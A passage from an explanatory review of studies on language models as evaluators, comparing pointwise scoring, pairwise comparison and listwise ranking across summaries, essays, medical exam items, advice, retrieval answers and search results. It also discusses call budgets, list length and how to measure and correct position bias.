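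That account fits GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral 7B, but Llama-2-chat and every model above 220 million parameters in the 2023 study improved on consistency. Those models started from much lower correlations (0.20 or less). Pairwise comparison can help a judge whose pointwise scores are poor, even when most pairs are equal, but it can hurt one whose scores are already fairly good.

The results on the HANNA stories are harder to explain. The two 7B models gained little from pairwise comparison, and Llama-2-chat's agreement with human raters on story complexity fell from 0.33 to 0.17. Liu and colleagues suggest that small models can't cope with two long stories in one prompt, or that they favour the longer one, but they didn't test either explanation.

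### Is the problem the scale or the standard?

Liu and colleagues also tried to find out why an LLM's scores differ from people's. They split the probability of a score into two parts, using Bayes' rule:

P(score given text) ∝ P(text given score) × P(score)

The last term is the prior, which is how often the judge gives each score across all texts. The other term is the likelihood, which describes the kind of text that the judge associates with each score. Liu and colleagues treat the likelihood as the judge's evaluation standard. A judge could disagree with people because of its prior, for example if it tends to give a 4 to any text, or because of its likelihood, for example if its standard for a coherent summary differs from theirs.

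If the judge's prior is its only error, a simple correction is to multiply its probability for each score by how often people give that score, divide by how often the judge gives it, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives a 4 to 60% of all texts and a 5 to 20%, while people give a 4 to 30% and a 5 to 40%. For one summary, the judge puts 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5. The correction halves the first probability and doubles the second, giving 0.3 and 0.8. After rescaling, these become 27% and 73%, so the judge's most likely score changes from 4 to 5.

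Liu and colleagues applied this correction to coherence scores. The average gap between the judge's scores and people's fell from 1.62 points to 1.16 on HANNA, but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. They concluded that the main problem is the scoring standard, and that pairwise comparison should help because models and people differ less in their comparisons than in their scores.

The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the error on HANNA fell by 28%, so the judge's scoring habits weren't trivial there. Different standards also don't explain all of the remaining error. Two people with the same standards would still score some stories differently, and the test doesn't measure by how much.

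The second half doesn't follow from the test. The test measures error in points, but the case for PairS depends on how the summaries are ranked. A judge that scored every summary one point lower than people do would have an error of 1 and a perfect rank correlation. And if the judge's standard of coherence differs from people's, it could apply the same wrong standard when it compares summaries. The evidence that comparison helps comes from the correlations above.

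The test also doesn't show the effect of preference training, which inspired PairS, because Liu and colleagues never compared a model before and after such training. In the 2023 results, some of comparison's largest leads over scoring came with FlanT5, which was trained on a large collection of instruction tasks, not on human preferences between answers. So a model doesn't need preference training to be better at comparing than at scoring, though such training might still add to the lead. FlanT5 had also been trained to choose, since many of its tasks ask the model to pick from a set of options.

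### Essays

In *Pair2Score*, extra training on pairs did little for a small essay-scoring model. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) reports much larger gains from comparison, in a system that needs no human scores for training. The judge writes a short explanation, then says which of two essays on the same topic is better or calls a tie. The researchers had it judge 5,000 random pairs in both orders and recorded a tie when the two verdicts conflicted. They then trained a small neural network to turn each essay's embedding (a numerical summary of its text) into a quality score that fits the verdicts.

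They measured agreement with human grades using quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. "Trait scoring" in the table is an earlier method in which the judge scores several aspects of an essay separately and a program combines the scores.

| Judge | School essays: plain / trait / pairwise | TOEFL essays: plain / trait / pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.43 / 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.13 / 0.59 / 0.54 |
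| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.32 / 0.35 / 0.64 | 0.17 / 0.37 / 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 / 0.39 / 0.67 | 0.02 / 0.36 / 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.63 | 0.12 / 0.53 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 / 0.49 / 0.65 | 0.24 / 0.53 / 0.65 |

The comparison-based system outperformed the better of the two scoring methods in nine of the ten cases. The exception was Mistral-7B on the TOEFL essays, where more than half of the model's judgments changed when the order of the essays was reversed.

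We can't credit all of this to the format, because kappa depends on the grades themselves and the system stretches its results so that the weakest essay gets the lowest grade and the strongest gets the highest. A judge that scores essays one at a time can rank them correctly and still get a low kappa if it marks too harshly or bunches its grades together. This probably explains some of the very low kappa values for plain scoring on the TOEFL essays, where human grades have only three levels.

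Some of the agreement with human raters also comes from the neural network. Shibata and Miyamura trained it on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts about 90% of the essays, then had it grade the other 10%, which the judge had not compared. Kappa was 0.629 on the school essays, against 0.630 when the judge had compared the graded essays. On the TOEFL essays it was 0.641 against 0.658. The network evidently learns the general features of a good essay from the judge's verdicts and smooths out errors in single verdicts. Training the same network on the judge's pointwise scores might smooth out their errors too, so a fair comparison of the two formats would need to include that version.

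### Exam questions and advice

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested how well six open models could predict the difficulty of medical licensing questions. It used 667 questions from the USMLE, the exam for US doctors, and 528 from the PANCE, the exam for physician assistants. In the pointwise format, the judge estimated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100. In the pairwise format, it picked which of two questions examinees would find harder, and a Bradley-Terry model combined the answers.

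The labels come from real examinees' results, so the study doesn't measure agreement with human raters. It is useful here because nobody compared or scored the questions by hand, so neither format matches the way the labels were made. Comparison gave the higher correlation in 11 of 12 cases. With the best judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, the correlation rose from 0.349 with rating to 0.424 with comparison on the USMLE, and from 0.411 to 0.439 on the PANCE. The exception was the older Gemma 3 27B on the PANCE, where the correlation was poor with both formats and fell from 0.154 to 0.062. Xiong and colleagues cite an earlier result by Raina and Gales with the same pattern, where ChatGPT-3.5 reached 0.404 by comparing and 0.183 by rating on 658 reading questions.

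Xiong and colleagues suggest that absolute ratings suffer because the model doesn't know how able the examinees are. That would explain ratings that are too high or too low overall, but such shifts don't affect Spearman's correlation. The explanation works only if the missing knowledge also distorts the ranking of the questions.

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to comfort some advice-seekers and challenge others, as people do. They needed a judge to measure how close a reply's approach was to a human one. In one version, the judge gave each reply separate scores for how soothing it was and how well it engaged with the facts and the person's own choices. In the other, the judge received the human reply alongside several candidates and rated how much warmer or harsher, and how much more or less engaged,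 each candidate was than the human reply. The researchers call this second version comparison, but in the terms used here it is joint scoring against a reference, averaged over two orders.

The researchers ran both versions on 300 situations with six candidate replies each, using two open judges, Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B. The correlation between the two judges was 0.71 for relative ratings and only 0.36 for separate scores. The researchers also used one judge to build training pairs, each with a better and a worse reply. The other judge agreed about which reply was better in 87% to 90% of the pairs built from relative ratings, but in only about half of those built from separate scores, which is no better than chance.

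These figures measure how far two models agree with each other, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake. The gap was smaller when the judgements were checked against the majority of human rankings, with 73% accuracy for comparative judgements and between 63% and 69% for separate scores. A finer scale could also account for part of the higher reliability, because the separate score for soothing had only three levels, while the relative rating had five and its average over two orders can take nine values.

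For the overall quality of advice, Kumar and colleagues found that separate scores were already reliable, with a correlation between judges of 0.59 among replies from the same model and 0.78 between models. They also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on replies selected by each kind of judgement. When the judge selected replies for closeness to the human approach, relative ratings produced a better model. By Gemma's ratings, it pushed back in 44% of the situations that called for it, compared with 39% for separate scores (37% and 31% by Qwen's). When the judge selected for general quality, the two formats gave almost the same results. Each training result comes from a single run, but the results fit the reliability figures in that seeing replies together helped more with a subtle, relative property than with general quality.

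### Studies where scoring does as well

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, tested how well Google's Gemini models judge systems that answer questions by looking up Romanian administrative documents. The three criteria were faithfulness (the answer sticks to the document), answer relevance (the answer addresses the question), and context relevance (the retrieved text has no unnecessary material). For each criterion, the researchers had Gemini create 100 pairs, each with a good example and a deliberately flawed one, and two native speakers chose the better example in each pair. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the speakers' choice.

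| Judge and language | Faithfulness: scoring / pairwise | Answer relevance: scoring / pairwise | Context relevance: scoring / pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Romanian | 86% / 85% | 83% / 90% | 70% / 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Romanian | 82% / 81% | 83% / 80% | 0% / 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Romanian | 76% / 76% | 76% / 77% | 2% / 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 85% / 88% | 69% / 73% | 85% / 78% |
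| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 90% / 92% | 89% / 92% | 90% / 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, English | 86% / 85% | 70% / 82% | 20% / 32% |

Creanga and Dinu recommend comparison for answer relevance because Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 90% with it in Romanian. The newer Gemini 3 Pro showed the reverse, reaching 83% with scoring and 80% with comparison. Across the table, comparison does better than scoring in ten cases, worse in six and equally well in two. With 100 pairs, each percentage near 85% has a standard error of almost four points, so most of these gaps could easily be due to chance.

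The human raters had to choose one of two answers, which should have favoured the pairwise judge. Pairwise judging still had no clear lead, which suggests that these judges had little to gain from seeing both answers, at least when one had a planted flaw.

The paper's explanation, that the model lacks the reasoning to notice irrelevant text, does not account for the figures near zero. A judge that noticed no difference and had to choose would agree with people about half the time. If it agreed in only 8% of forced choices, it must have consistently preferred the other option, or the program must have misread its answers. The flawed example was the original text plus an unrelated page, and a judge may well consider a longer extract that contains the answer just as relevant. If so, the prompt did not make the criterion clear, and changing the format would not fix that.

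More elaborate scoring methods beat pairwise comparison on two of the three criteria. For faithfulness, Creanga and Dinu also had the judge split each answer into statements and check each one against the document. The score is the share of statements that pass. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in Romanian, this method agreed with human raters 96% of the time, about ten points more than either of the simpler formats. For context relevance, a method that counts the essential sentences reached 79%. For answer relevance, pairwise comparison reached 90% and the more elaborate method 85%.

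Examples in the prompt can close the gap too. In the study of political texts by Licht and colleagues, pointwise scoring matched or beat pairwise comparison once the prompt included five examples. This may be partly because examples show the judge what a 3 or a 7 means. A pairwise judge needs examples less because it can compare the two texts with each other. Most of the studies in which pairwise comparison did better gave the judge no examples, so they tested pointwise scoring where it is likely to be weakest.

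This evidence doesn't include comparisons by the strongest models of 2026. Xiong and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but only on separate ratings. With one rating per question, it reached correlations of 0.443 on the USMLE and 0.488 on the PANCE. The best open judge's comparisons, combined with simple facts such as the length of the question, reached 0.425 and 0.450 on the same test questions. These differences are within the margin of error, so one rating from a stronger model was about as good as dozens of comparisons by a weaker one. Kumar and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 only for separate scores, so we don't know whether either model would do better by comparing.

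### More calls or a better format?

Most of these studies gave the pairwise judge many more calls than the pointwise judge. To rank the 16 summaries of one SummEval article, Liusie and colleagues used 16 calls for pointwise judging and 240 for pairwise. Each summary's pairwise rank pooled the results of 30 comparisons, while its pointwise rank depended on a single score. With 240 calls, the pointwise judge could have scored every summary 15 times.

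A study that pools many comparisons but collects only one score per text could find a large advantage for pairwise judging even if a single comparison were no more accurate than a pair of scores. In the earlier example, with a quality gap of 0.5 and score noise of 1, single scores order two texts correctly 64% of the time, while averages of 15 independent scores would do so 91% of the time.

An LLM's repeated scores aren't independent, though. Even at higher temperatures, the average of many samples approaches the probability-weighted mean, which can be computed from one call if the model's probabilities are available. G-Eval is thus a reasonable stand-in for a judge that scores each text many times with the same prompt. It did better than pairwise comparison for Llama-2-13B on coherence, but for GPT-4-turbo most of comparison's lead remained. Comparisons have an advantage over repeated scores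 because each new opponent changes the prompt and may expose a different error.

Results from Liusie and colleagues show the effect of the budget more directly. They measured how often FlanT5-3B ordered pairs of summaries by coherence the same way humans did. Using pairwise comparisons, it agreed with the human order 68.0% of the time with two summaries and two calls, and 70.9% of the time with all 16 summaries and 240 calls. Its pointwise scores had a correlation of 0.145 with human ratings, which corresponds to about 55% of pairs in the right order if the scores are roughly normal. So this judge had most of its pairwise advantage with only two summaries and two calls, the same number of calls needed to score both summaries.

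PairS also needs far fewer calls than a full set of comparisons. Its simple version sorts 16 summaries with between 32 and 49 comparisons, each in one order, which is two or three times as many calls as scoring. With GPT-4-turbo, this version gave the same coherence correlation as the more careful one, 0.53, so the extra calls probably don't explain the whole gain over scoring. Extra calls don't guarantee a gain either. On HANNA's 1,056 stories, Mistral 7B made about seven comparisons per story and reached a correlation of 0.29, compared with 0.30 from one score per story.

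The exam study has the clearest evidence on this point because Xiong and colleagues repeated their analysis with fewer comparisons. They showed the judge each pair in both orders, so 5 comparisons per question required 5 calls per question, and 40 required 40. The table shows correlations with real difficulty.

| Judge | USMLE: one rating / 5 / 40 comparisons | PANCE: one rating / 5 / 40 comparisons |
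|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.349 / 0.384 / 0.424 | 0.411 / 0.402 / 0.439 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.263 / 0.349 / 0.396 | 0.249 / 0.296 / 0.348 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.288 / 0.297 / 0.342 | 0.226 / 0.269 / 0.318 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.239 / 0.245 / 0.294 | 0.176 / 0.213 / 0.246 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.134 / 0.210 / 0.232 | 0.131 / 0.124 / 0.158 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.077 / 0.158 / 0.174 | 0.154 / 0.056 / 0.062 |

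With 5 comparisons per question instead of 40, pairwise comparison's average lead over the single rating across the six judges shrinks from 0.085 to 0.049 on the USMLE and from 0.037 to 0.002 on the PANCE. The extra calls therefore account for a large part of the lead on the USMLE and nearly all of it on the PANCE, and even 5 comparisons use more calls than the single rating did. Most judges reached about 95% of their final correlation with 10 to 15 comparisons per question.

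The advice study offers an estimate of what equal reliability costs. If two judges' scores have a correlation of r, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the correlation after averaging k judgements on each side:

reliability of the average = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Kumar and colleagues set a target reliability of 0.8. Reaching it would take about 7 judgements with separate scores (r = 0.36) and 1.6 with relative ratings (r = 0.71). On this estimate, separate scoring needs more than four times as many judgements, so a fair comparison of the formats might allow several scores for each relative rating.

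The formula assumes that each judgement has new errors, so the seven scores would have to come from different judges or prompts. Each relative rating is also an average over two orders of the replies, although one call can rate several replies. The ratio depends on the property being judged. For general quality, the formula gives about 2.8 separate scores when the replies come from one model and 1.1 when they come from different models.

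## Experiments on ranking a whole list in one prompt

A listwise judge ranks all the items in one reply instead of comparing each pair in a separate call. If comparison helps because the judge can apply one standard to everything in the prompt, ranking a list should help at least as much as comparing pairs. But the judge also has to read more and decide more at once, which could cancel the gain.

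### How list prompts work

The prompt gives each answer a label, usually a letter or a number, and specifies a format for the reply. Wang and colleagues shuffled seven answers, labelled them A to G, and asked for the letters in order from best to worst. A program then converts the ranking of N answers into N(N − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, which is 21 for seven answers, 190 for 20 and 4,950 for 100. One misplaced answer can reverse many of these preferences. If the judge puts the best of 20 answers last, for example, 19 are wrong.

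The judge writes the list one label at a time, choosing the best of seven answers, then the best of the remaining six, and so on. The written list gives only the order, but the judge's probabilities also show how close each choice was. Suppose that, with three answers, the judge gives A 60%, B 30% and C 10% for first place and writes A. For second place it gives B 55% and C 45%. Wang and colleagues measure its preference for B over C by dividing B's probability by the combined probability of B and C at each step. This gives 75% and then 55%, which they average to get 65%.

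There are several variations on this direct ranking:

- The judge can write a verdict on every pair before it writes the list. With seven answers, that means 21 verdicts in a row.
- The judge can give each answer a score as well as a rank, which combines listwise judging with joint scoring.
- The judge can name only the best answer. With four answers, this implies three preferences instead of six. Malik and colleagues tried it on RewardBench 2, along with separate ratings from 1 to 10, which often tied. They report whichever method worked better for each judge, so the published scores don't show which format won.
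- The judge can rank a long list in overlapping sections, called sliding windows.

Sliding windows are common in search, where a judge may have to reorder 100 results that a simpler system has roughly ordered. The judge ranks results 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and continues up to 1 to 20. The ten best results in each window move up into the next, so a good result can move from the bottom of the list to the top in nine calls. However, a good result that the judge wrongly puts in the lower half of a window is left out of the next one. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) analyzed one fine-tuned model and found many relevant passages "trapped" near their starting positions.

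### GPT-4o with six or seven answers

Wang and colleagues tested list ranking on three datasets. They used only GPT-4o because they thought the task was too long and difficult for their smaller judges. The table gives the percentage of implied preferences that matched the labels, with half credit for ties.

| What the researchers checked | MT-Bench | Nectar | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written pairwise verdicts | 80.8% | 80.4% | 62.1% |
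| List written after those verdicts | 83.7% | 82.2% | 62.4% |
| Direct list | 86.8% | 86.1% | 69.9% |

Reading the preferences from the judge's probabilities instead of its written reply changed these figures by less than one percentage point. Using the probabilities, direct lists scored 85.9% on MT-Bench.

The MT-Bench column is the best evidence about agreement with people. It covers lists of six answers and uses the pairs on which all the human voters agreed. Wang and colleagues used the same pairs for every format, so the results are directly comparable. Pairwise judging scored between 84.7% and 87.3%, depending on the prompt and how they read the verdict. With about 1,100 pairs, the standard error is at least one point, so lists and pairwise comparisons did about equally well. Judging a list of six takes one call, compared with 30 for pairwise judging.

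Listwise judging's lead over pointwise scoring is less certain. With no explanation before the score, pointwise judging on a scale of 1 to 9 reached 80.5% when Wang and colleagues took the likeliest score, six points below direct listwise judging. It reached 83.2% when they took the probability-weighted mean, less than three points below the corresponding listwise result. More than half of the listwise advantage therefore depended on whether they used the likeliest score or the mean.

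Writing the pairwise verdicts first made the lists worse on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that this step, like writing an explanation before a score, commits the judge too early and hides its uncertainty. The verdicts were also poor. The judge wrote them all in a row, with no reasoning and with each pair in only one order. The final list was more accurate than the verdicts on MT-Bench but probably inherited some of their mistakes. So the experiment doesn't show that careful reasoning before a ranking would hurt. Direct lists, though, were the most sensitive to the order of the answers in the prompt.

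The Nectar figures measure agreement with GPT-4o, not with people. Nectar has seven answers per prompt, and Wang and colleagues made the labels by having GPT-4o compare the answers in pairs. When GPT-4o saw all seven answers together, it repeated 86.1% of its own pairwise choices. If it favours long answers in both formats, that bias increases the measured agreement.

RM-Bench has three good and three flawed answers per prompt, written in different styles so that a judge can't rely on length or formatting. Direct lists did much better on RM-Bench than lists written after comparisons, but the study gives no pointwise or pairwise results for it.

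### Search results and finer scales

Search researchers have tested much longer lists, and many concluded that language models are better at ranking documents than at scoring them one by one. But the pointwise prompts in these comparisons often asked only whether a document was relevant, yes or no. If a judge sorts 100 documents into two groups, most of them tie. In *Likert or Not*, Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025) tested whether listwise prompts still do better when pointwise prompts use a finer scale.

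For each query, the experiment used the top 100 documents from a keyword search, each cut to its first 300 words. The pointwise judge scored one document at a time on a scale with 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11 points, each described in words. The listwise judge ranked all 100 documents in windows of 20, then reranked the top 50, then the top 20. This takes 14 calls per query, and the paper estimates that it uses about 3.4 times as many tokens as pointwise scoring.

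They measured the results with NDCG@10, a standard measure of search quality. It adds up the human relevance labels of the top ten documents, dividing each label by log₂(position + 1), so a document in third place counts half as much as one in first place. It then divides the total by the highest total possible, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows GPT-4o's average score over all ten public datasets and its scores on four of them.

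| Format | Average of ten | Covid | SciFact | News | Touché |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring, 2 points | 0.527 | 0.776 | 0.706 | 0.429 | 0.427 |
| Scoring, 3 points | 0.558 | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.472 | 0.417 |
| Scoring, 5 points | 0.568 | 0.820 | 0.744 | 0.479 | 0.400 |
| Scoring, 7 points | 0.574 | 0.851 | 0.758 | 0.484 | 0.387 |
| Scoring, 11 points | 0.571 | 0.849 | 0.753 | 0.487 | 0.359 |
| Listwise ranking | 0.585 | 0.852 | 0.799 | 0.531 | 0.373 |

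On average, ranking a list scores 0.058 higher than rating on a two-point scale and 0.014 higher than rating on an 11-point scale, so the finer scale removes about three quarters of the advantage. Most of the improvement comes from the first few points added to the scale. On Touché, a dataset about arguments, finer scales made the results worse. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their general relevance prompt doesn't suit that task.

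They then compared lists with the 11-point scale on four models, and added two private datasets of documents about US federal tax.

| Model | Ten public datasets: scoring / list | Tax documents: scoring / list | Tax passages: scoring / list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.571 / 0.585 | 0.619 / 0.645 | 0.519 / 0.541 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.582 / 0.572 | 0.600 / 0.619 | 0.511 / 0.538 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.562 / 0.563 | not tested | not tested |
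| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.561 / 0.582 | 0.564 / 0.626 | 0.479 / 0.534 |

Lists were significantly better in only 9 of the 40 combinations of model and public dataset, all of them on DBpedia, SciFact or News. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the formats are equal, but Claude's average was lower with lists. A second sorting method, which ranks each batch of documents alongside the same ten reference documents, gave similar results, so the choice of sorting method doesn't explain the small lead.

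The comparison wasn't quite even. Listwise ranking had an advantage because it used about three times as many tokens, and most documents appeared in more than one call. Scoring was also at a disadvantage because Godfrey and colleagues used only the most likely score for each document. With 100 documents and 11 possible scores, there must have been many ties. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would have broken most of them, but this requires token probabilities, which some of the models' providers didn't fully supply.

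The tax datasets give stronger evidence for listwise ranking, which was significantly better in 11 of 12 tests, counting both sorting methods. Godfrey and colleagues note that models may have memorised public benchmarks, which would push both formats towards the same accuracy and hide a real difference. The tax labels are private, so models couldn't have memorised them. The specialised content of tax documents may also matter, and the paper doesn't establish the cause. Labels that match the listwise format can't explain the lead, because the tax experts put each document or passage into one of three or four relevance categories instead of ranking them.

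Godfrey and colleagues also asked for a score and a rank in the same reply. With GPT-4o, this barely changed the quality of the ranking. They then measured how well the scores separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Scores given in a list were significantly better than separate scores in 10 of the 40 combinations, and significantly worse in 15 or 17, depending on the measure. For GPT-4o, scoring in a list instead of separately raised the chance that a relevant document outscored an irrelevant one from 92% to 98% on SciFact, but lowered it from 89% to 81% on Covid.

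One possible reason is that a document's score depends partly on the other documents in the list. A decent document may get an 8 among poor ones and a 5 among good ones. Such scores can still rank the results for one query correctly, but they are less useful for deciding whether a document is relevant at all. Showing documents together may therefore improve the ranking without improving the scores.

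Search relevance also differs from preference between answers. Most of the 100 documents may have little to do with the query, and a judge scores well on NDCG@10 by finding the few that do. A judge of chatbot answers usually has to choose among replies that all address the question but differ in accuracy, clarity or detail. These experiments show that a coarse scale can exaggerate the advantage of lists, but the size of the effect may differ when the labels are people's preferences.

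### Do long lists overload the judge?

Cognitive load, an obvious explanation for mistakes on long lists, could refer to at least four problems in a language model: the prompt is longer, the model has more comparisons to make, it may omit or repeat an item, and it may treat items differently depending on their position. Each problem has its own remedy, so it matters which one causes the mistakes.

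Liu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Sliding Windows Are Not the End*, had models rank the same 100 search results either in windows of 20 or all together in one prompt. The table shows average NDCG@10 on eight datasets.

| Model | Windows of 20 | All 100 in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.531 | 0.508 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.512 | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.494 | 0.407 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.452 | 0.430 |
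| Mistral-7B | 0.452 | 0.401 |

All five models did worse with the full list than with windows. The three small models left the list in a worse order than the original keyword search, which scored 0.438. GPT-4o's loss was modest, and one long prompt cost about half as much as the windows.

The experiment changes several things at once, so this apparent overload may have other explanations. Each window has a shorter prompt than the full list and implies 190 pairwise preferences instead of 4,950. With windows, the model also ranks most passages more than once, which can improve a ranking on its own. When a fine-tuned Mistral model ranked its own output again on one dataset, its NDCG@10 rose from 0.726 to 0.739. On the same dataset, GPT-4o scored only 0.008 higher with windows than with the full list, so ranking passages again could account for that entire gap.

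Training also removed the disadvantage. Liu, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's rankings for 1,000 queries. The version trained on full lists scored 0.524, and the one trained and tested with windows scored 0.519. A model of this size can therefore rank 100 passages in one prompt, at least when they arrive in a helpful order. When the researchers shuffled the passages on one dataset, the full-list version's score fell from 0.73 to 0.20, so it must have relied heavily on the original keyword ranking.

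They also tested this model on lists of different lengths. On one dataset, its score rose from 0.658 with 20 passages to 0.710 with 60 and 0.726 with 100. The longer lists included relevant passages that the shorter ones left out, which raised the best achievable result, so the higher scores don't mean that longer lists are easier. An experiment on list length has to keep the content fixed to separate the difficulty of the list from the quality of its passages.

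Two studies on tasks other than judging separate the causes better. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) isolates prompt length. It tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve all the relevant information. The paper proposes having the model recite the relevant evidence first and then solve the problem from that shorter text. This would help less with ranking, because every answer in the list is relevant evidence.

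Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of prompt length. They used questions that a model can answer from two to four Wikipedia paragraphs, and mixed these with distracting paragraphs on related topics, for a total of 20. They then removed distracting paragraphs in stages and lengthened the remaining paragraphs with text from the same articles, so the prompt stayed equally long and the useful information stayed in about the same place. Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 scored up to 10% higher with fewer documents, while Qwen2 was unaffected.

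Levy and colleagues also found that the large models did better with more documents when the added ones were random paragraphs instead of related ones. This suggests that the similarity of the documents, and not just their number, confuses the models. A list of answers to the same question may be difficult for the same reason, since the answers have a lot in common. But a listwise judge has to evaluate every answer, whereas a model doing question answering can ignore the extra documents.

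Missing items are easier to detect and fix. Godfrey and colleagues found that models sometimes left documents out of their rankings. The researchers retried failed calls up to three times, then put any missing document in last place. If the judge left out the best of 20 documents, this rule would make the omission look like a serious error of judgement. Forcing replies into a fixed format almost eliminated badly formed ones on the models that supported it. A study of long lists should report how many replies were incomplete, because a drop in accuracy could be due to formatting.

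*Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) tested how an item's position in the prompt affects its ranking. It ranked films and books by the probability the model gave each item's label, so no items could go missing from the results. The study shuffled lists of 15, 25 and 50 items 20 times each. Llama-3.2-3B put items from early in the prompt into its top five less often than later ones. GPT-4o favoured early answers in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, so no single correction for position would suit every judge. Bito, Ren and He counted an item as relevant if the user later interacted with it, so their results don't measure agreement with people's judgements of quality.

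The MT-Bench experiment is the closest thing to a test of how list length affects agreement with human preferences. GPT-4o judged the same pairs of answers both with only those two in the prompt and with four others alongside them. Its accuracy was about 85% to 87% with pairs and about 86% or 87% with lists, so there is no sign that having six answers in the prompt made it less accurate. However, the prompts differed in wording, and the pairwise judge had the advantage of seeing both orders. The pairs were also relatively easy, since all the human voters agreed on them.

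No published experiment appears to have measured agreement with human preferences as lists grow well beyond seven answers. Researchers could adapt Levy and colleagues' method to test this. They would start with pairs of answers that people had already compared, then have the judge rank each pair along with 2, 6 or 14 other answers to the same question. They would pad the shorter prompts to the same length, shuffle the positions and reject incomplete lists. If accuracy on the original pairs still fell as the list grew, the number of answers would be the likely cause.

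## Order-swap experiments: how position in the prompt changes the verdict

The order of two answers in a prompt doesn't affect which one is better. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders, it must have picked the worse answer once, unless the two are equally good.

### Measuring position bias

To measure position bias, researchers show the judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. Without ties, the judge can pick the same answer both times, the first position both times, or the second position both times. If F is the share of pairs where the first position wins twice, and S is the share where the second position does, then

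flip rate = F + S

lean towards the first position = (F − S) ÷ 2

The flip rate is how often swapping the answers changes the verdict. The lean is how far the first position's share of all verdicts exceeds 50%. If a judge picks the first position in both orders for 20% of pairs and the second position in both orders for 10%, the flip rate is 30% and the first position wins 55% of the time, a lean of 5 points. If both shares are 15%, the flip rate is still 30% but there is no lean. Reporting only the lean can therefore miss most of the problem. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the average lean towards the first answer was modest, but only 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same after the swap.

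Some verdicts would change even without a swap. A judge that chose at random would change its verdict on half the pairs while favoring neither position. To separate this randomness from the effect of order, researchers also repeat the same prompt. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, repeated prompts with four small open judges, set to always pick the most likely output. On 100 pairs, repeating the prompt changed no verdicts, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model on replications of political science studies. Repeating 493 comparisons gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, but swapping the order changed the winner in almost 9% of pairs.

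Randomness alone can't explain very high flip rates. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped. Picking at random between "first", "second" and "tie" would produce a rate of 67%.

### Averaging the two orders

Suppose a judge gives A a 0.7 probability of being better than B when A comes first, but only 0.4 when A comes second. Swapping the order changes the verdict from A to B. The two-order procedure averages the probabilities to get 0.55, a slight preference for A. The effect of position on this pair is half the difference between the probabilities, 0.15, which raises A's probability above the average when A comes first and lowers it by the same amount when A comes second.

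*The Format is the Filter* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to verdicts on a five-step scale, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better", where A and B refer to positions. If v₁ is the verdict in the original order and v₂ the verdict after the swap, then

preference = (v₁ − v₂) ÷ 2

position effect = (v₁ + v₂) ÷ 2

This model assumes that position adds the same amount in both orders, which can be wrong near the ends of the scale. But it explains why close pairs flip more often, because the verdict changes whenever the position effect is larger than the judge's preference.

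When the judge returns only a winner, studies usually call the pair a tie if the two orders produce different winners, as Zheng and colleagues did. This removes the position bias but doesn't necessarily raise agreement with people. Suppose a judge flips on 30% of pairs and is right on 80% of the others. On a pair that flips, the judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so using a single randomly chosen order gives 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71% accuracy. Counting the flipped pairs as ties with half credit also gives 71%. Dropping the ties raises accuracy to 80%, but only because the study no longer counts the difficult pairs. Averaging the judge's probabilities across the two orders before choosing a winner can do better, because it uses the strength of each preference.

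### Correcting the lean directly

Liusie and colleagues use a different correction. If p is the probability that the judge gives to the answer in first position, the corrected probability is

p′ = ap ÷ (ap + 1 − p)

where a is a constant chosen so that each position wins half of the comparisons. If the judge leans towards the first position, a is below 1.

In the example, the first position gets 0.7 when A is there and 0.6 when B is there. With a = 0.5, these become 0.54 and 0.43, so A now wins in both orders. This has the same effect as raising the threshold for a first-place win from 50% to 1 ÷ (1 + a), or 67%. Finding a requires no human labels. If the sample includes every pair in both orders, the right threshold is the median value of p.

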